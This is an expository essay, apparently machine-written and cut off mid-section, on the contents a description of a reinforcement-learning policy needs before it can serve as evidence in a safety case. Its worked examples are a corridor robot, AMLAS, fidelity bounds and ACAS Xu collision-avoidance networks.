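# What a whole-policy description must contain to support a safety argument

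## Policies, whole-policy descriptions and safety cases

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A thermostat's policy is a line or two that an engineer wrote. In a robot or game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning, the policy is usually in the weights of a neural network, where people cannot read it directly. Researchers have therefore tried to describe whole policies by showing people selected pieces of behaviour, fitting a decision tree to the network, or searching for a short program that acts as the network does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents.

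Safety engineers have an older tradition, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Work on describing policies connects to this tradition when someone uses a description of a policy as evidence in a safety case.

### An agent in a corridor

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Take a delivery robot in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 5 holds the door where the robot must leave its parcel, and cell 0 opens onto a staircase. At each step the robot is in some cell, its state, and takes one of two actions, left or right. It then receives a number, the reward: +10 for reaching the door, −10 for falling down the stairs, −1 for any other step. A run from the start to the door or the stairs is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. (Most researchers also discount later rewards slightly, which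 a short corridor makes unnecessary.)

The policy, usually written π, maps each state to an action or, if it is stochastic, to probabilities over actions. An agent that sees only part of the state acts on that part, called its observation. Suppose training has produced the policy "always go right". The value function Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In cell 2, going right is worth −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Going left first adds one step out and one step back, so it is worth 6. In cell 1, going right is worth 7 and going left is worth −10. Going left instead of right therefore lowers the return by 17 points in cell 1 but by only 2 in cells 2, 3 and 4.

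The state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment. If every delivery starts in cell 2, this robot spends a third of its steps in each of cells 2, 3 and 4, and none in cell 1. A log of a thousand ordinary deliveries would therefore contain no data on cell 1, the one cell where a mistake is serious, even though a passer-by could nudge the robot into it.

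*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic version of the same task. A simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a goal among unsafe zones and one obstacle. The reward grows as the vehicle nears the goal, with 0.1 subtracted for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The state consists of 48 range-sensor readings and the action of two wheel speeds, so nobody could write out the policy's values cell by cell.

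### Explaining one decision and describing the whole policy

A local explanation explains why the controller chose an action in a particular state, whereas a global explanation summarises the entire policy in a form people can follow, such as a set of rules or source code (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026, *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*). Some researchers use "global" more loosely. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also counts accounts of how the agent learns or of the decision problem it faces. A safety argument needs a global explanation in the narrower sense, one that describes what the policy does over all its inputs, because a claim about a whole mission covers every state the mission might reach.

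*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) uses the term "complete explanation" for a human-readable function that gives the agent's behaviour in each state. This is the most demanding form of global account. For the corridor robot, "go right" is a complete explanation. For a large network, people usually choose among three less demanding forms.

A policy summary is a small selection of states or clips, or a text or graph built from them. Clips show how the real network behaves, but only in the selected states, so viewers have to guess how it behaves in others.

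A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on features of the state, with an action at the end of each branch. For example, if the obstacle is closer than 0.3 metres and to the left, turn right. In decision-tree distillation, researchers train the tree to imitate the network. Trees are the most common interpretable substitute for an opaque policy, used in 17 of the 34 works on such substitutes that Saulières counts. A tree gives an action for every input, but that action may differ from the network's.

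A program can also contain loops, arithmetic and named sub-steps, and researchers find one by searching through the programs that can be written in a restricted language. The difference between trees and programs is partly a matter of notation. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), for example, translates simple policies of several kinds into one common language to compare how easily a person could follow them.

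Fidelity is the usual measure of how well a tree or program matches its network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of states in which both choose the same action. In practice, this percentage is calculated over the tested states, which are rarely all states. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes empirical fidelity, which is measured on a finite set of points, from functional equivalence, which requires the simple model g to match the original h, so that g(x) = h(x), for every input x in the domain of interest.

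A fidelity score depends heavily on which states are tested. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the tree learns from states reached by running the original policy and the tree itself, so common situations dominate. A trivial description can also score highly. *ReShap* (2026) omits one type of surrogate for two Atari games because the recorded play of one trained agent contained fewer than two distinct actions. On those recordings, a one-line description naming that single action would have scored 100%. Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally, whether it loses 2 points or 17. Deproost and colleagues' distillation method addresses this by using the original agent's Q-values to find states where the simpler model's action is poor.

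### The parts of a safety case

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the practice has since spread to rail, aviation, medical devices and other fields. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the parts of a safety case with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The claim must specify the pump (the one in the design document), the use (the one in the user's guide), and the level of safety (each risk reduced as low as reasonably practicable). It holds only within these operating conditions. Engineers then divide the claim by hazard (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection) and keep dividing until a test result or an analysis can directly support each sub-claim. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical notation.

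Hawkins's method also requires developers to write down doubts at every level of the argument while they are still building it. Some doubts rebut a claim with evidence that it is false. For example, the pump's developers may believe they have listed all hazards, then receive a report of an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Other doubts undercut a claim by showing that the support offered for it doesn't count, though the claim may still be true. If a team argues that it has found every threat because it held a structured brainstorm, a critic may object that brainstorming is a poor way to find threats. Developers can answer doubts about the quality of a document or test in a separate confidence argument, which keeps the main argument about risk readable.

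Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

Developers of frontier AI systems have recently taken up safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that much of this work amounts to arguing that a system is safe because tests before release found nothing bad. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. The objection also applies to policy descriptions, because a description written after training can help explain a test result but cannot make up for careless design.

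### Where evidence about a learned component enters

The most developed method for machine-learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run from scoping and safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. In the paper's worked example, the requirement that a car must stop at stop signs becomes a requirement that its stop-sign detector correctly detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

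Evidence about the finished component enters the safety argument mainly at the verification stage, as test results, formal proof or both. Test results also require a claim that the test data were adequate and the test platform realistic, and a proof requires a claim that the formal model is "sufficiently representative" of the learned model and its operating environment. If engineers prove something about a decision tree but the vehicle runs the network, the tree is the formal model, and the proof applies to the network only if the tree is sufficiently representative of the network and its operating environment.

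Even a perfect description of the policy would support only one branch of the full safety case. In the stop-sign example, the brakes and the camera need their own arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach, with BIG standing for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded.

AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, where a single action is hard to judge as safe or unsafe without the steps that follow. Their delivery vehicle had to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching the goal before its energy ran out, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than a tenth of missions. The developers tested the trained vehicle, and a separate verification team then ran random trials, ran further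 trials starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and carried out a formal analysis.

| Evidence | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

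The vehicle met all three criteria in random trials but failed two of them near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

The sampling error on the success rate is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 trials and about six with 250, so neither 60.2% nor 57.6% is enough to show whether the true rate is above 60%. The rise of about half in time spent in unsafe zones is a clearer warning. Those times are also averages, whereas the requirement appears to limit each mission, so many missions could exceed 20 timesteps even though the average is 16.

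The last row of the table is the nearest the example comes to a whole-policy description. The verifiers reduced the state to four items: the stage of the journey, the energy left, the distance to the obstacle and the distance to the unsafe zones. They used 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities of moving between these simplified states, then calculated how likely each outcome was by model checking, an exhaustive computation over the formal model. The results resemble those of the random trials and do not show the trouble near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues say that engineers must assess whether such a model still captures the important elements of the system.

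As printed, the formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The published results fit the intended reading, so this is probably just a typographical error. But a proof only establishes that the formula holds as written, and AMLAS calls for a separate justification that the formula expresses the safety requirement.

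### Describing a network or replacing it

A safety case can use a description of a policy in two ways. In descriptive use, the network stays deployed and the description is evidence about it. In replacement use, the description is deployed instead of the network. The same decision tree can serve either purpose, but the safety argument differs.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known attack on descriptive use. Rudin argues that a separate explanation model cannot be completely faithful to the original, because if it were, nobody would need the original. A model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no reason to trust either model. Two models can also agree on outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool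 that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. Rudin points out that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

She concludes that engineers should deploy the interpretable model. Her argument is strong where such a model exists and works, but it does not entirely rule out using an interpretable model to describe a different deployed policy. A safety case may not need the description to match the policy everywhere if engineers can bound the disagreements that matter for the claim being made.

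When the account replaces the network, faithfulness is no longer an issue because there is no network left to misrepresent. The account must instead perform well enough itself, and it needs its own tests because the network's results do not transfer to it. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) notes that practitioners may choose a tree or a program even if it performs somewhat worse. Rudin denies that performance has to suffer, and reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in her own work on predicting failures in New York's power grid. That work made predictions from structured data, so it is weaker evidence about controllers that act thousands of times in a row.

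Researchers measure a surrogate's agreement with the network's actions separately from the return it earns, as in *ReShap*, and the two can diverge. In the SILVER experiments with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the decision tree outperformed the network policy it was derived from. That result is a reason to deploy the tree but also a reason to doubt it as a description of the network, since it could hardly have scored higher without acting differently somewhere.

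The direction of an error also matters. Suppose a tree matches the corridor robot's network in cells 2, 3 and 4 but goes left in cell 1, where the network goes right. If the tree is deployed in place of the network, it sends the robot down the stairs the first time someone nudges it back into cell 1. If the tree is only used to describe the network, the error causes a false alarm. Now suppose the network goes left in cell 1 and the tree goes right. Deploying the tree would remove the hazard, but relying on it as a description would hide the network's hazard from readers.

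## What the argument needs from the description

When engineers use a description as evidence about a network that stays deployed, they infer that the policy is safe because the description is safe. The description can be a tree, a program or a written rule, as long as it covers behaviour over all inputs. The inference is invalid because something true of the description may be false of the policy. Engineers can make it valid by adding premises, which determine what the description must contain.

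The safety argument has four premises. First, according to a model of the environment, an agent that followed the description from starting conditions in a declared range would cause harm in at most a share p of its runs. Second, within that range, the policy departs from the description so rarely that the departures add at most δ to this share. Third, the model predicts the real effects of actions well enough. Fourth, operators will keep the agent within the range. If all four hold, the policy will cause harm in at most p + δ of its real runs.

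Six requirements follow:

1. a declared range of inputs, so that readers know where the conclusion applies;
2. coverage of the rare states in which a wrong action does serious damage;
3. the features that separate the intended goal from other goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training;
4. an error bound, which limits how far the policy can depart from the account;
5. a link from actions to outcomes, through a model of the environment;
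6. a form that a person or a tool can check.

Several of these have precedents in published guidance, but the list as a whole comes from the inference above, not from any standard. The closest match is *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), which draws 19 criteria for explanations of self-driving systems from four publications on vehicle safety and machine learning, including AMLAS. One criterion is a directed chain of cause and effect from an input condition to a hazardous behaviour. Another is a list of the conditions that trigger failures. The paper then scores six kinds of explanation method only on whether each produces the right type of output. A ranked list of important features, for example, cannot be a causal chain, however accurate the ranking. The paper stresses that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient, since a causal chain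 can contain wrong links, and it leaves the accuracy of explanations as an open problem.

### The declared range and the states that matter

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical agents, proposes that the top claim of an assurance case name the model version, the distribution of tasks and the operating domain, among other details. Developers should also state which changes would require them to restrict or recheck the claim. A policy description should state the range of conditions it covers, including at least the starting states, the disturbances that can occur during a run, and the length of a run. For example, the range might be that the corridor robot starts in cell 2 and nobody touches it, or that it starts anywhere from cell 1 to cell 4 and people may push it. The description "always go right" is worded the same for both ranges,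 but a thousand logs of undisturbed deliveries are evidence only for the narrower one.

Engineers do not fully control which states their data cover. Imrie and colleagues point out that the reward function influences which states a reinforcement learning agent explores, and so affects the data as well as the training. A robot that loses points for approaching the staircase will tend to stay away from it, so its training records may contain little about how it behaves there.

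The corridor also shows why covering the relevant states is different from having high fidelity. The robot can only fall down the stairs by going left from cell 1. Suppose the real policy goes right everywhere, and a bad account describes it as going left in cells 2, 3 and 4 and right in cell 1. This account has a fidelity of zero on ordinary deliveries, which never visit cell 1. It still supports the claim that the robot never falls, because it is correct about the only cell where a fall can start. An account that is correct about cells 2, 3 and 4 but wrong about cell 1 has a fidelity of 100% on the same deliveries, yet it doesn't support the claim.

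In larger systems, engineers can look for the equivalent of cell 1, a set of boundary states that every path to harm must pass through. The description then has to be right about the boundary, while errors elsewhere affect performance but not this claim. Finding the boundary requires a model of how the system moves, and the boundary may be very large in a system with many dimensions. High average fidelity can hide a failure at the boundary in real systems too, including aircraft collision avoidance.

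### Features that separate the intended goal from its substitutes

Engineers declare a range in terms of the features they thought of, but an agent will eventually meet a combination they did not think of. Its behavior then depends on what it has learned to pursue. In the robot's training, the door was always at the right-hand end of the corridor, so "go right" and "go to the door" prescribe the same action in every training state, and both descriptions have a fidelity of 100%. In a second building, where the door is on the left and the stairs are on the right, a robot that learned to go to the door delivers its parcel, while one that learned to go right falls down the stairs. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in this way.

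To separate the two goals, the description must treat "right" and "towards the door" as different features, and the evidence for it must include states where they call for different actions. A decision tree fitted only to the first corridor cannot meet the second condition, because the two features agree throughout its data and fitting cannot distinguish them.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, worked through a medical case with the same difficulty. Their network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. It advises clinicians and does not act itself. They chose a convolutional neural network because it distinguished the two groups of patients best, scoring 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression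 scored 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808, so in this case the interpretable models that Rudin recommends were less accurate.

For a global explanation, Jia and colleagues ranked the network's 25 input features by their average influence on the prediction. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by the oxygen fraction in the air supply and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking, and Jia and colleagues used it in their safety argument as evidence of a valid clinical association. They also generated counterfactuals, altered versions of a patient's record that reverse the prediction. For the one patient they present, at least five features had to change.

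This evidence makes it less likely that the network relies on something absurd, but it may still rely on a plausible substitute for readiness. In all three counterfactuals, the ventilator mode, which clinicians set, differs from the original, and the patient has successfully completed a breathing trial, whereas the original record contains no trial result. These are signs that a patient is ready, but they may also be signs that staff have already started preparing to remove the tube. A network that had learned to recognise these preparations could produce much the same ranking as one that had learned to recognise readiness. The difference would matter in a hospital where staff waited for the network's advice before they began preparing. To tell the two apart, researchers would need records in which patients were ready but staff had not started preparing, or the reverse.

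Explanations helped more directly with debugging. Jia and colleagues trained two versions of the network, one with and one without patients who had needed the tube put back within 48 hours. They took a patient on whom the two versions disagreed and calculated which training records had pushed the prediction the wrong way. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from the group who had needed the tube put back, which supported leaving that group out. A single test patient is weak evidence for such a decision, although the wider distribution of influences within the group also supported it.

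Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations have a valuable role in safety assurance but are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". They mark several branches of their safety argument as undeveloped, say that one patient cannot establish robustness, and expect that clinical trials will often be necessary as well. Similarly, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for Britain's health service that makes global and local explanations a regular part of the clinical safety case, as supporting evidence for validation.

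### A form that a person or a tool can check

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument template for claims about interpretability. As described in *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021), the template's top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, meaning a time, a setting and an audience. Developers start by asking why the project needs interpretability.

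What the description must contain depends on its purpose. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy programme, Ward distinguishes projects that must explain accidents afterwards from projects in which an accident may be impermissible, so developers need to predict the model's behaviour in advance. A safety argument about a whole policy belongs in the second group. Its audience is a reviewer or software such as a model checker. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward adds two checks on a finished explanation: whether it suits its audience and whether it is faithful to the system. The York work is therefore a clear precedent for requiring a checkable form, but only a partial precedent for the error bound, because it calls for faithfulness without specifying how much is enough.

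Software can check every branch of a tree with thousands of branches, but only for the property it was given. An experienced engineer may notice that the property leaves out a hazard, but cannot read thousands of branches carefully. A safety case may therefore need a full description for the software and a shorter one for the engineer, with a note of what the shorter one omits. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) warns that interpretations presented as more rigorous and complete than they are will contribute to unjustified trust.

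### Deriving the error bound

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that developers show that their simplifications and models are "true enough for the decision in hand". For a policy and its account, "true enough" can be expressed as a number, derived in four steps.

First, we can imagine two copies of the environment that start in the same state. The policy controls one copy and the account controls the other. The same sequence of random numbers determines every chance event in both, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. If the policy chooses at random, the policy and the account share the random numbers for those choices as well.

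Second, as long as the policy and the account choose the same action, both copies move to the same next state. The two runs are therefore identical up to the first disagreement. If the policy and the account never disagree, the runs are identical to the end, so either both cause harm or neither does.

Third, it follows that every harmful run of the policy is either a run in which the account also causes harm or a run that contains a disagreement. In symbols:

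P(harm under policy) ≤ P(harm under account) + P(any disagreement in a run)

Fourth, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If a run has at most H steps, and the policy and account disagree on average in a share ε of the states the policy visits, the chance of any disagreement in a run is at most H × ε. Writing p for the account's own probability of harm gives:

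P(harm under policy) ≤ p + Hε

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) states this bound for decision trees that imitate drone controllers, but with the real figures the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

The bound holds only if ε is measured on states that the policy visits or on states that the account visits when it is in control. Either set works because the first disagreement always occurs in a state that both have reached. Even a very high fidelity score does not support the bound if it comes from randomly generated inputs or from recordings of people playing a game.

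Long runs are the main practical difficulty. With a fidelity of 99% and runs of 100 steps, Hε, the upper bound on the probability that a run contains a disagreement, equals 1 and so provides no information. The description's usefulness depends heavily on how the disagreements are spread across runs. Suppose engineers record 1,000 runs of 100 steps and find 1,000 disagreements. If all of them fall in the same ten runs, only 1% of runs are affected, and the description may still be useful. If each run contains one, the description gives the safety argument no support. Because fidelity is 99% in both cases, a safety case should report the share of runs that contain any disagreement, which researchers can count from the same recordings.

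Even this figure may be pessimistic, because most disagreements may be harmless. But a disagreement may leave the policy in a state that the account would never have reached, and an analysis that followed the account from its usual starting states doesn't cover what happens next, so counting only the harmful disagreements isn't enough. Engineers can safely ignore a disagreement if they know that it leaves the agent in a state from which harm is still avoidable, and that the policy will avoid that harm. They can ignore the corridor robot's choices in cells 2, 3 and 4 for this reason, provided that it goes right in cell 1.

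### From actions to outcomes

A policy description specifies actions, but a safety property concerns outcomes. The rule "turn right if the obstacle is closer than 0.3 metres and to the left" is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody specifies the vehicle's speed and how sharply it can turn. This information comes from a model of the environment, which may be a set of equations, a simulator or a table of transition probabilities. The figure p is always relative to that model.

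The four-step derivation can also include the model's errors. Suppose that in any state, after any action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within η of the true value. At each step, the modelled run and the real run can then diverge because of a disagreement about the action or an error in the model, so the bound becomes p + H(ε + η). The term Hη remains even if the account matches the policy perfectly. In a run of 100 steps, a model that is wrong by 0.1 percentage points at each step can add ten percentage points to the probability of harm.

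Researchers rarely know η for a real environment. Imrie and colleagues, who worked in simulation, describe moving to a physical robot as an added challenge for future work. The evidence for p and the evidence for ε must also apply to the same conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence with different limits of validity. If engineers calculate p for every possible starting position but measure disagreements only on ordinary missions, the sum of the two is a valid bound only for ordinary missions.

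### A comparison with testing the policy directly

Suppose a safety case claims that a policy causes harm in at most 1 run in 1,000, and an exhaustive calculation shows that following the engineers' account of the policy would cause harm in 1 run in 5,000. Subtracting 0.02% from 0.1% leaves 0.08%, so the policy may disagree with the account in at most 1 run in 1,250. If runs last 100 steps and the engineers rely on fidelity alone, the policy and the account must disagree on average in no more than 8 steps in a million, which is a fidelity of at least 99.9992%.

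To show with 95% confidence that disagreements are this rare, the engineers need about 3,750 test runs without one. If the true share of runs with a disagreement is d, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − d)ⁿ. The engineers need enough runs that this chance would be at most 5% if d were at the limit of 0.0008. Setting (1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/d for small d, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it means that after n runs without an event, one can be 95% confident that the event's true rate is below 3/n.

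They could instead have tested the policy itself and ignored the account. Under the same rule, they would have needed about 3,000 harmless runs to show that harm occurs in at most 1 run in 1,000.

The account has made the task harder. It has raised the number of runs by a quarter and made the test stricter, since a single harmless disagreement now counts as a failure. With one disagreement, the engineers would need about 5,900 runs to reach the same confidence. Whatever the figures, testing through the account never takes fewer runs than direct testing. If the claim allows harm in a share c of runs, direct testing takes about 3/c runs and testing through the account takes about 3/(c − p). The two are equal only when the account is perfectly safe, with p = 0.

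The example also favours the account by assuming that p comes from an exhaustive calculation. If the engineers had estimated p by sampling too, they would have needed about 15,000 harmless runs of the account to establish 1 in 5,000. Adding two bounds that each have 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence in the total, because either bound might be wrong.

Going through the account has one practical advantage. The account and the policy reach the same states until they first disagree, so engineers can let the account control the system and record what the policy would have done. They can collect all 3,750 runs this way without exposing anyone to the policy's actions, which matters if the system is a car or a ventilator. If no run contains a disagreement, an engineer might reasonably ask why they shouldn't keep the account in control, which is what Rudin would recommend.

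### What an account has to offer beyond sampling

If sampling is the only thing that connects an account to its policy, ordinary tests could give a safety case most of what the account does, with less work. An account is worth the effort when it gives engineers something that no number of sampled runs can. There are at least three possibilities.

**Exhaustive checking.** A tool can check an account against every state in the declared range, including states that a million random runs would miss. It needs a formal model of the environment and an account written in a formal language. The result only carries over to the policy if the agreement between policy and account has also been checked in every state. Otherwise the sampled disagreement rate dominates the bound, however thorough the proof about the account. To avoid this, engineers can prove that the policy and the account choose the same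 action throughout the range, or they can deploy the account itself. They can also write a looser account that gives a set of permitted actions for each state, such as "never drive forward when an obstacle is within 0.3 metres ahead". If they prove that the policy always stays within the permitted actions and that every sequence of permitted actions is safe, it follows that the policy is safe, even though the account doesn't predict exactly what the vehicle will do.

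**Causes.** Test results show that a policy failed in certain runs but not which feature of those runs was responsible. Engineers who know the cause can correct it and predict where else it will operate. To find it, they need to change one feature, hold the others fixed and observe whether the action changes. Passive records are a poor substitute. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, rain and changes in brightness, to 1,996 real driving clips and ran a driving model on them. A direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven affected the planned path. The causal model they fitted to the data linked only three of the disturbances to the path, or four at a less strict statistical threshold. In one clip, a change in brightness came with a deviation of 32 metres, yet a popular method of ranking features placed brightness eighth. All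 the evidence comes from one driving model, and the researchers scored the methods themselves, but the result suggests that a causal account of a policy can still miss real causes.

The rule of three applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If near-obstacle starts make up 2% of test runs and 20% of runs in a new warehouse, a disagreement rate of 0.08% in testing could become 0.8% in use, because all the disagreements might come from those starts. If such starts never occurred in testing, the tests put no limit on the disagreement rate for them. Rare states are a problem even when the distribution stays the same. If 1 mission in 100 starts near an obstacle, 3,000 random missions include about 30 such starts, and 30 clean runs only show that the vehicle fails in fewer than 10% of missions that start there. Engineers can lower that limit to 1% with 300 clean runs deliberately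 started near the obstacle, and an account of the policy may help them choose the starting points. But these tests still cover only conditions that somebody thought to try. To extend the argument to untried conditions, engineers need either a proof of agreement that covers those conditions or evidence that the causes of the policy's behaviour stay the same there. They also need a model of the environment that remains accurate in those conditions.

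## Aircraft collision avoidance: a policy written out in full

ACAS Xu gives a drone turning instructions when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote the policy out as lookup tables, with an action for every state on a fixed grid, so engineers start with a complete account of the policy. A tree or a program usually only approximates such an account. Other researchers later compressed the tables into neural networks and analysed both versions. ACAS Xu is therefore a good test of how much a complete account contributes to a safety argument.

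### Seven inputs and five advisories

Once a second, the system assesses the position of the drone (the "ownship") relative to a nearby aircraft (the "intruder"). It uses seven inputs: the distance between them, the direction of the intruder from the ownship, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory. The last input helps keep the advisories consistent from one second to the next.

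The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no manoeuvre. "Weak left" and "weak right" are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" are turns of 3 degrees per second.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe where the tables come from. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. They then attached penalties to bad outcomes. According to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, a near mid-air collision has a large negative value and an advisory a small one, so the system avoids turning the aircraft for no reason. Dynamic programming then computes a score for every action in every state from the scores of the states that could follow. The result is the corridor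 robot's value function Q(s, a) on a vastly larger scale. (Some papers reverse the sign and call the scores costs.)

In the simplest case, the system looks up the grid point nearest to the current state and issues the advisory with the best score there. When the sensors are uncertain, it takes several likely states, weights their scores by probability and picks the advisory with the best total. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each. The scores therefore matter even though the drone receives only an advisory.

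*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 relative headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft. That makes 89,799,840 states per table, or about 449 million in all. Each table takes up 944 MB, too much for many of the small computers on drones.

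### Compressing the tables into 45 networks

Julian and colleagues wanted to shrink an earlier table of about 2 GB to under 120 MB so that it would run on existing certified hardware. They first tried decision trees of up to 100 MB, which gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of its states. A single neural network of 2.4 MB reduced this to 2.02%.

In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can change the advice. With ordinary training, which minimises the squared error in the scores, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Agreement on turns rose to 90–94% when Julian and colleagues put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's.

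The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Forty-five small networks therefore replaced it, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Together they take up less than 3 MB and run slightly faster than the table.

In a simulation of 10 million encounters with noisy sensors, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final set of networks. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,472 near-collisions with the table and 1,451 with the networks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier set of 45 networks did worse, at 1.846 in 10,000.

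The researchers tested the networks directly, so the table serves only as a benchmark in this evidence. An argument that relied on the table would have failed. With one decision per second and 2.02% disagreement, the bound Hε on the chance of any disagreement in a one-minute encounter is 60 × 0.0202, or about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The 2.02% is also the wrong ε for this bound because it counts every grid point once, regardless of how often aircraft pass through it.

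### Agreement where a turn is needed

Boniol and colleagues compared the advice of five of the 45 networks, one for each table, with the advice in the tables. They did this separately for states that need a manoeuvre and states that do not. The last column below shows what the overall agreement would be if, for illustration, 95% of states needed no manoeuvre.

| Network | No manoeuvre needed | Manoeuvre needed | Overall, with a 95:5 mix |
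|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% | 96.3% |

In this mix, overall agreement is a poor guide to how the networks behave when another aircraft is dangerously close. Network 4 has the highest overall agreement but gives the table's advice in fewer than 60% of the states that need a turn. Network 3 has the lowest overall agreement but the second highest in the states that need a turn. A safety case should therefore report fidelity region by region, with regions chosen by where a wrong action does damage.

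These percentages probably do not measure compression alone, because the networks appear to come from an older version of the tables. The 45 networks existed by 2017, but Boniol and colleagues cite a December 2020 standard for the grid, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu*. Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million states across all previous advisories, about a quarter of the current number. It had nine values of τ instead of the current ten, and the researchers revised its scores during their project because too many alerts stopped and restarted.

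A missing penalty may also have distorted the comparison. For their later networks, Julian and colleagues removed a penalty on "clear of conflict" from the training data, because its sharp edges were hard to learn, and added it back to the network's output. If the tested networks were of this kind and the comparison did not add the penalty back, they would seem too reluctant to turn. But the penalty applies only after a turn advisory, so it cannot explain the 57% for network 1, which, by the usual numbering, handles encounters with no turn in progress.

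These figures don't show how much of the disagreement compression caused. Julian and colleagues' 90–94% on turns suggests that a network can match its own table much better, although that figure comes from the single large network. If a safety case used today's tables to describe these particular networks, the description would be wrong in about a third or more of the states where a turn is needed, whatever the cause.

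### Proofs about single advisories

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of the networks themselves. Their solver searches a whole region of inputs, including everything between the grid points, for an input that violates a given property. If none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

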